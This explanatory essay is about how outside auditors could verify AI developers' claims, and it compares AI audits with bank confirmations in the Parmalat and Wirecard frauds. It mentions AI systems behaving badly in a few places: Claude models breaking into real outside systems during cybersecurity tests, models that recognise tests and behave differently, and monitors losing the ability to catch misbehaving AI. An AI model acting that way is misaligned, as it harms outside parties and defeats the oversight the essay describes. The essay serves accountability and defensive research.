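In 2024, Gao and colleagues published a text-only test that compares a batch of replies from the API with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. Its median power (its chance of catching a real difference) was about 77% across a range of alterations, using an average of ten samples per question. They then tried it on commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of 31 differed detectably from Meta's released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because a provider may have compressed the model openly or configured it badly.

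*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a later method that can use ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider is less likely to spot the audit questions and route them to the genuine model. For each question, the auditor takes one reply from the API and many from a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and notes where the API's reply ranks. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many questions about a tenth of its replies should land in each tenth. If the replies bunch up near one end, the models differ.

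Honest variation is a further difficulty. Providers choose settings such as temperature, which makes replies more or less random, and often add hidden instructions to each request. These change the replies even when the model is the right one. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate such settings from partial substitution, where a provider answers, say, one request in ten with a cheaper model. It gives each reply a score:

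score = (how surprising the reply is to the claimed model − how surprising that model's own replies typically are) ÷ the standard deviation of the latter

The test calculates this at a temperature matched to the service's. Changing a setting tends to shift all the scores together, while partly substituting another model adds a minority of replies that the claimed model would rarely produce.

On 26 honest services with plain settings, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Competing tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests, where 20 replies would come from the wrong model.

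Suppose that 50 of 1,000 providers cheat in this way. At 69% power, the test would flag about 35 of them, but at a 6.9% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 66 of the 950 honest providers. Only about a third of the flagged providers would be cheating, and about 15 cheating providers would pass. An assessor could reasonably use a result like this to decide which providers to investigate further, but not to accuse any of them.

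All these methods need a trusted copy of the model, or at least its probabilities. Researchers can download a copy if the developer has published the weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so the company under suspicion holds the only copy that could settle the question. An assessor could compare the model it tested with the one the public uses, since that needs only text from both. But the developer runs both services, and the two may differ for good reasons, such as when the assessor asked for a version with some safeguards switched off.

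Even without covert swapping, the developer can release a different model the day after the assessor tests the one named on the label.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement noted in small print that it had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was a different model from the one anyone could download.

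LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score so that readers could see what voters had liked. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving Meta after disagreements over its direction, but his description fits what LMArena had already established about its leaderboard.

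The votes on the leaderboard were real, and the experimental model had earned its score, but readers took that score to describe the model they could use. The figure on Bank of Beijing's website was similarly misleading. It correctly recorded what Kangde Xin had paid into a pool, but the company could not necessarily withdraw that amount.

Meta also had the chance to choose its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, though it did allow private testing. If 27 versions are equally good and each score contains a random error of typically 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, even if every test was fair. A reader who sees only the highest score can't correct for this without knowing how many versions were tested.

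Outsiders discovered the difference quickly because Meta had published Maverick's weights and anyone could run the released version. If Meta had kept the weights private, people might have suspected that the public version was worse, but LMArena would have needed Meta's cooperation to be sure which model it was testing.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside assessment so far, examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI doing the research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

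According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

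Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the data included scores for models Anthropic had never released and the dates when most employees could start using each model. An outsider who watches only public launches would miss those dates, even though a model that helps build its successor matters from the day staff get it.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree on the conclusion.

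METR could better check the scores for released models, because outsiders can run the same benchmarks on them and an invented score would risk exposure. For unreleased models, METR had only Anthropic's scores. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to test those models itself. If Anthropic had invented both the scores and matching training metrics, the two would have agreed for the same reason that Wirecard's transaction data agreed with its partners' statements.

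There is no sign that anything like this happened. METR could question the researchers who produced the numbers, and a fabrication would be harder to sustain because each researcher would have to know the false story. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

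It was even harder to determine how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR guessed about 80%, but called the figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Parmalat's managers knew how much money the company had, whereas an AI developer may be unable to give a true figure on a question like this even if it wants to.

### Redaction and withholding

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published report. METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen this evidence and could still base its judgment on it, but the redactions made that judgment harder for the public to check. METR described much of the redacted material as open to several interpretations, and said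 that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR tried to limit the damage from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. This is plausible, since a working method for speeding up AI research would be very valuable to a competitor. It also means that companies will often be least willing to publish the most persuasive evidence about acceleration.

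Financial auditors also normally keep their evidence from readers. The public saw EY's opinion on Wirecard but not its working papers. However, regulators can read an audit firm's files and punish it for bad work, as Germany's regulator eventually did with EY, whereas no equivalent body inspects METR.

Withholding, unlike redaction, leaves the assessor itself without the evidence. Anthropic could turn down individual requests during METR's assessment, although METR received more than it had expected. An assessor can report a refused request but not a record that nobody mentioned to it, so published redactions reveal very little about how much a company has withheld.

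Anthropic has since given up some of this control. In October it began giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors have. Under the terms Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in certain categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Researchers who can search the company's internal tools depend less on employees to choose the documents, so the arrangement addresses withholding as well as redaction. But Anthropic still grants the access, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

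### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's own report

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

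A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was arguably true of that indicator. But nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, and "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

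METR found the discrepancy because it could compare what Anthropic wrote for internal use with what it wrote for outsiders. This was a good check on selective presentation, which is probably a more common problem than fabrication, but it did not independently confirm the facts, because Anthropic wrote both versions. The discrepancy is also mild evidence that Anthropic had not doctored the file, since a company doing that would be unlikely to leave the 1.97 in it.

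In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to show much about overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results. Carelessness explains this error at least as well as dishonesty does. A single answer can matter in a small survey, and an outsider with only the published summary could not have noticed the mistake.

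The February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied its drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what readers would be missing.

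### How independent is the assessor?

A confirming party or assessor that depends on the auditee can be a poor check even if it is truthful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would force many METR staff to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there.

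METR is more independent of AI companies financially than socially. It is funded by donations, and it accepts access and free model use from the companies but no fees. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could lose any one company's goodwill without running short of money. Wirecard, by contrast, paid EY, its auditor.

But METR can't do this work without the companies' cooperation. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses the terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and none could veto the public report. However, any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its information. METR also set a fairly high bar for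 objecting to redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

Leaving out a claim that you can't defend is ordinary good practice. Letting a company withdraw without telling readers is more troubling, because a company with something to hide could have used that option to keep itself out of the report. All four companies stayed in this time, but if one had left, readers would have seen a report on three companies and had no reason to suspect that a fourth had taken part.

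Gyges's argument shows that METR couldn't force Anthropic to do anything, but not that METR's findings are wrong. METR published two unwelcome judgments about Anthropic's risk reports within six months, and Anthropic gave it more access between the two. A captured assessor would probably have behaved differently, though one that objects only on minor points might behave the same way.

### Has any AI developer forged audit evidence?

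Nobody has publicly shown that an AI developer forged evidence for an outside assessor. The known cases are the miscounted survey answer, the cautious wording about a factor of two, and Meta's special leaderboard entry. All three concern how a company presented real results, so it would be unfair to treat any of them as a smaller version of the forgery at Parmalat.

The clean record is also weak evidence that no AI developer has forged anything. Parmalat's accounts looked clean too until somebody contacted the bank. Outsiders have carried out few deep assessments of AI developers, nearly all at companies that volunteered, and most were not designed to detect forgery. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

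A developer that wanted to mislead would also seldom need to forge anything. Parmalat had to fake a letter because its auditor expected one from Bank of America. An AI developer can run a test twenty times and report the best run, or leave out the model its staff use when asked about "deployed models". Each document would be genuine, so checking logos and signatures would not reveal the deception.

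### Why there is often no bank to ask

A bank deposit is a debt the bank owes, so the bank keeps its own record of it and loses money if that record is wrong. A false balance in a company's accounts therefore always conflicts with the bank's records, and the auditor's problem is to reach those records.

Many facts about an AI model involve only the developer. Suppose a developer claims that it never trained a model to hide its reasoning. No customer, supplier or bank took part in the training, so no outsider has a record that could contradict the claim. An auditor can check a bank balance by writing to the bank at an independently obtained address, but here the assessor has no third party to write to. The assessor can study the finished model for traces, but several different training histories might produce the same behaviour.

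Some facts about an AI developer can be checked with a second party. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out, a customer can keep its own copy of each conversation, and an outside laboratory that ran a test has the results. These facts are more like cash balances, which a bank can confirm, and an assessor who asks only the developer about them is repeating Consob's mistake. For other facts, someone would have to create an independent record before a dispute arises, either by having an outsider present at the time or by building equipment whose records the developer can't change.

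Claims that something never happened are the hardest to verify. A developer may honestly report no incidents because its monitoring missed them, and its logs would look the same as if none had occurred. Grant Thornton needed only one fax from New York to learn that €3.95 billion did not exist. But an assessor checking whether a model ever sabotaged its developer's research would have to search months of the model's work on the developer's computers, probably with help from another of the developer's models.

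## Who or what could confirm an AI developer's claims independently?

No outsider has a complete record of what an AI developer does, but several have part of one. Cloud companies have billing records, customers keep the replies they receive, and cryptographic methods can now create some records that a developer can't change without being detected. An auditor who uses none of these has to rely on the developer's word.

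### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust. Several of the co-authors work for METR and other groups that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about what the lower levels would miss.

| Level | Length and access | What it would catch | What it would miss | Rough cost |
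|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly an API, with some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Models and training runs that nobody mentions; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, compute records and interviews across the company | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
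| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods new to the designers; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

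At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company states. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively lying, so a developer with a well-forged log could pass an audit at either level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The audits they recommend for now would therefore catch carelessness and selective reporting much better than fraud. Those audits are a sensible place to start, since the known lapses at AI developers have involved carelessness and selective reporting.

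Some outside reviews fall short even of AAL-1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. METR's newer arrangement, with staff-level access and no veto, is closer to AAL-2. It also meets one condition of AAL-3, that the auditor's money come from somebody other than the auditee. But METR has no authority to examine whatever it likes, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

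The levels apply to whole companies, because an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about its developer. A developer typically has many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for a single customer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible or best-behaved of them and missing a riskier one. Parmalat's group auditor had a similar blind spot at Bonlat, which another firm audited.

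### Cloud companies and chip suppliers

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer knows how many it supplied, when they ran and what it charged, but rarely what they computed. Suppose a developer states that it trained no large model last spring, but its cloud company's bills show 50,000 chips running around the clock from March to May. The chips may have been answering customers' questions. But customer traffic usually rises and falls over the day, while a training run keeps the same chips busy for weeks, so hourly usage figures would help an auditor tell the two uses apart.

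Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. The auditor compares all the computing power a company had with the uses it has declared, and looks for any that is unaccounted for. They consider this technically hard to do well, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing on trust.

Some of the best-informed cloud companies also own part of the developer. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A cloud investor is a poor confirming party by that standard, because it owns shares in the developer and earns rent from it. Its position is much like that of Citadelle, the trustee Wirecard chose.

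Lying would be harder for a large cloud company than it was for Citadelle's director, who owned the firm and could put any figure on its letterhead. A false usage record at Amazon would have to match meters, invoices and revenue figures that other people keep for other purposes. An auditor should therefore get those existing records from a cloud investor, preferably by reading them directly in the billing system, and give much less weight to a letter written for the audit.

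Google and Meta also train models in their own data centres, where no landlord keeps a separate record. An auditor could ask the electricity supplier how much power a site used. That figure would put an upper limit on how many chips could have been running there, but it would not show what they were doing.

A chip supplier can confirm how many chips it sold to a developer, which is most useful when that number is higher than the one in the developer's records. If Nvidia delivered 100,000 chips and the developer's records account for 80,000, the auditor should ask where the other 20,000 are. Matching totals don't show how the developer used the chips or how many more it rented elsewhere. Suppliers are also not always independent of developers. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, and Google designs many of its own chips.

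### Customers and employees

Customers can confirm what they asked a model and how it responded, because they can store both where the developer can't reach them. A developer could not recruit millions of customers to help deceive an auditor, and the auditor can choose a few to ask without telling the developer which.

But customers see only the outside of the public service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers and outside auditors typically get a fixed interface. They can't control how the provider runs the model or read its internal logs, and they can check only afterwards. Their records are therefore good evidence of the model's output but poor evidence of which model produced it. The records also contain nothing about the models that a developer's own staff use.

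Employees do know about those models, as well as things no document contains, such as which results a manager decided to leave out. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

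Even an employee with legal protection may be biased, whether by a grudge or by owning shares that would lose value if the truth came out. An auditor should therefore treat a whistleblower's report as a lead and look for the records it points to. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would add bounties for people who reveal undeclared computing power. A bounty could offset some of an employee's potential losses, but it would probably also attract false reports.

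Silence from employees is only moderately reassuring. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden training run has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 40 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If only five know, it is about 10%. Both figures assume that employees act independently. People in one company tend to share the same fears and loyalties, so the figures overstate the chance of a report.

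### Fingerprints and signed logs

None of these outsiders normally has a record of exactly which model a developer tested or served. Cryptography offers ways to create one.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a model's weights without revealing the weights.

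Suppose a developer publishes a fingerprint of a model file on 1 March and an auditor tests a model on 10 March. If the auditor can run the hash function on the tested file, they can check whether it is the file from 1 March. If the auditor can reach the model only through an API, the fingerprint doesn't help, because the developer could publish one model's fingerprint and serve another model. In that case, someone other than the developer has to calculate the fingerprint from the file that is running. A cloud company that stores the weights to offer the model to its own clients might be able to do this.

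A reply also depends on what developers add to the weights: hidden instructions, filters, and software that selects which of several models will answer. Brundage and colleagues warn that even modest changes to these can alter how dangerous a system is, so the developer would need to fingerprint them too.

An append-only log extends the idea to a series of records. The developer signs each new entry with a secret key, and each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one. If someone edits the entry for 3 May, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in the entry for 4 May. The developer could still rewrite everything from 3 May onwards, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, which takes up a few dozen characters a day.

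The signature proves who made an entry, and the chain of fingerprints proves that nobody has changed it since, but neither proves that the entry was true when the developer wrote it. If Citadelle had entered its false balances in such a log, the log would have preserved them unchanged. If staff never enter an incident, the log has no visible gap.

Such a log would still make it much harder to invent old documents. If Wirecard had logged its payment instructions and an outsider had stored the fingerprints, KPMG could have seen that the instruction von Erffa forged in early 2020 had no entry from 2018. A developer with such a log would have to record a lie when the events happened, before it knew what an auditor would ask, and then keep every later entry consistent with it.

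A developer can also overlook some of its own logs, even when they are accurate. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet, and had found three break-ins into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering records for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

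So METR's involvement improved the evidence even before METR had received all of it. But the finding of only four incidents still comes from Anthropic's own search, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

### Tests inside attested hardware

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what program or model it is running. Some processors can produce one for an enclave, a sealed area whose memory should be unreadable even to the computer's owner. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without revealing their secrets to each other.

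The enclave starts a published program and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program and the key, using its maker's secret key. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then sends the enclave its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. The hardware signs a second statement tying the score to the fingerprints of the weights, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes that statement in a public log.

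When the developer later serves customers, it loads the weights into another enclave. The program there compares the weights' fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each customer can receive a signed statement that links the question, the reply, the model and its test score. These checks would expose a deliberate swap or an accidental mix-up between two versions.

The prototype was slow. It ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and produced 1.84 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second, while an ordinary graphics chip produced 202. By the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics chip. Most of that gap came from using a general-purpose processor, on which the same text would have cost $2.61 even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues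 expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, but such chips could not yet share one large model.

The model also had to be compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. Even if every signature is valid, an auditor who tests a compressed copy is not testing exactly the model that customers use. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of similar technology with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's chips, which has so far involved only small systems outside commercial use.

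With attestation, the auditor has to trust the hardware's maker instead of the developer. In the prototype, the maker was Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic. If Anthropic used the same system, one of its investors would be vouching for it. The developer could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that readers could choose which maker to trust. But then a breach of any one enclave could leak the weights and the questions.

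Attestation is also weaker where the developer holds the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from side effects such as timing, and others that make two memory addresses refer to the same location. Somebody who owns the machine can open the case and keep trying for as long as they like. If they extract the signing key, they can sign false statements that look genuine. An auditor should therefore prefer enclaves in a data centre that the developer doesn't run. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

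An enclave covers only the work that runs inside it. A developer could run the tested model in enclaves and a different one on ordinary servers, so an auditor would also need compute accounting.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove mathematically that it carried out a stated calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers it used. A developer can use one to prove that a particular set of weights earned a particular score without showing the auditor the weights. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to trust a hardware maker.

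*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit procedure in which the auditor first decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the model's weights by publishing a value that works like a fingerprint and can't later be made to fit a different model. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, because a developer who saw them before committing could train the model to do well on them. The developer runs the model on the texts and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor checks layer by layer.

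Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second for a text of 512 tokens. These timings include only the operations that the prototype covers, so a complete proof would take longer.

The procedure shows how well a finished model scores but not how the developer trained it. Proofs of training are still far too slow for large models. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each step of training an image-recognition network. A large language model is far bigger and takes a great many steps to train.

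Other systems prove which model wrote an individual reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, because the provider commits to the whole calculation and then reveals only the values along one path through it. This spot check can miss cheating elsewhere in the calculation. The proof is also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and exposes some of the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, so that many computers can work on it at once.

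The newest system is FlashProve, which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from that model. Anthropic has published the prototype's code, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

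At that price no provider would prove every reply, but an auditor could randomly choose which replies to have proved after customers had received them. If the overhead is a multiple of the ordinary cost of a reply, proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the provider's costs. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, a random sample of 500 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one reply from that model (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

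The provider would also have to fix in advance the random numbers that its model uses to choose each word. Otherwise it could search afterwards for numbers that would have led the right model to write the cheaper model's reply.

### Confirming that the tested model is the one customers use

Suppose an auditor has tested a model, and the developer claims that customers get the same model. The auditor could check this claim with the same steps used in a bank confirmation.

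The record to confirm is the fingerprint of the weights, instructions and filters that produced each reply. Before the tests, the developer enters M's fingerprints in an append-only log, and the auditor keeps a copy. The developer also logs the fingerprints of every later version before releasing it to customers.

The confirming party is the company that runs the data centre, and it should own no shares in the developer. The company still earns rent from the developer, so a letter from its manager would not be enough. The auditor wants signed statements from enclaves in the data centre. The auditor also recruits some ordinary customers, without telling the developer who they are, to supply copies of their questions and the replies they receive.

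The auditor then picks 1,000 of those replies at random and asks the data-centre company for the fingerprint of the model that produced each one. The auditor sends the request to an address it found independently. The request leaves out M's fingerprint, just as a blank confirmation form leaves out the balance.

The data-centre company sends the signed statements directly to the auditor. The auditor then checks the signatures with the hardware maker's public key and compares the fingerprints with the log, without going through the developer.

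Suppose 960 of the replies came from M, 30 came from a compressed version that the developer had logged weeks earlier, and 10 came from a version that isn't in the log. The log entry predates the request, so the developer didn't invent the compressed version in response, but the auditor still has to test it. The 10 unexplained replies are more worrying because they suggest that roughly 1% of all replies come from a model nobody has tested.

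Before mentioning those 10 to the developer, the auditor should ask the data-centre company to recheck them. In March 2016, EY instead told Wirecard about the trustee's denial and had a corrected letter the same day. If the developer later says it was trying out an update on a few customers, the auditor should obtain the updated weights, calculate their fingerprint, and run the original tests on them. If the developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence.

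Attestation at this scale isn't yet practical for the largest models, but an auditor can already do a rougher version, which Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2. The auditor keeps the replies from its own tests, collects more through ordinary customer accounts, and compares the two sets statistically. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to do this that needs only one token per answer. Language models are bad at picking random numbers, and each model picks certain numbers more often than others. An auditor can ask for a random number many times and check whether the same numbers come up most often in both sets.

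A statistical mismatch is much harder to interpret than a wrong fingerprint, because an honest provider's settings can also cause a mismatch. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a legitimate variant may resemble some other model more closely than the model it came from. The auditor could ask the developer to run M with the settings that customers currently get, and compare again. If the difference disappears, the settings probably explain it. But the developer runs both services, so the auditor would again depend on the party under audit.

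Even a perfect match can't make the original test more informative. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

### Secrecy, theft, cost and missing standards

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. But an auditor can confirm a fact without publishing it. Companies already show their secrets to possible buyers through "clean teams", whose members see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. A harder problem is that a few expert auditors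 would probably serve several rival developers and could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem, but so far they can handle only a few kinds of claims.

Theft of the weights is a more serious worry, because a thief could run a stolen model without any of the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. This risk is a strong argument against giving auditors a copy of the weights, but auditors can instead run their tests where the weights are held, in an enclave or on the developer's premises. The weights are safest inside the developer's own systems, but there the developer controls the evidence channel. An enclave in someone else's data centre is a reasonable compromise for running tests, though it is less suitable for the deep study of a model's internals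 that AAL-3 requires.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A million dollars for an AAL-2 audit is trivial to a company that spends billions on chips, although it would be a significant expense for a small developer. Staff time and delayed releases probably matter more than the fee. An overhead of 48 or 95 times would be prohibitive if it applied to all of a developer's traffic, but tests and random samples are a tiny share of that traffic.

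The lack of agreed standards is the hardest objection to answer. Stan reports a timetable under which the six companies that signed the White House accord must hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards for safety controls are due, so an auditor could start work with nothing to measure the company against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because those who do the work properly could otherwise lose business to those who don't. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, and an auditor wrote the Federal News Network commentary, so both writers might gain from such rules.

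They are still right about the incentive. If a developer can announce that it passed an independent audit whether the audit cost $300,000 or $1 million, it has little reason to pay for the better one. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, and they want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Setting up such a body could take years, but auditors can agree on basic procedures before it exists. In 1939, American accountants agreed to write to companies' customers to confirm what they owed, 63 years before Congress created the PCAOB.
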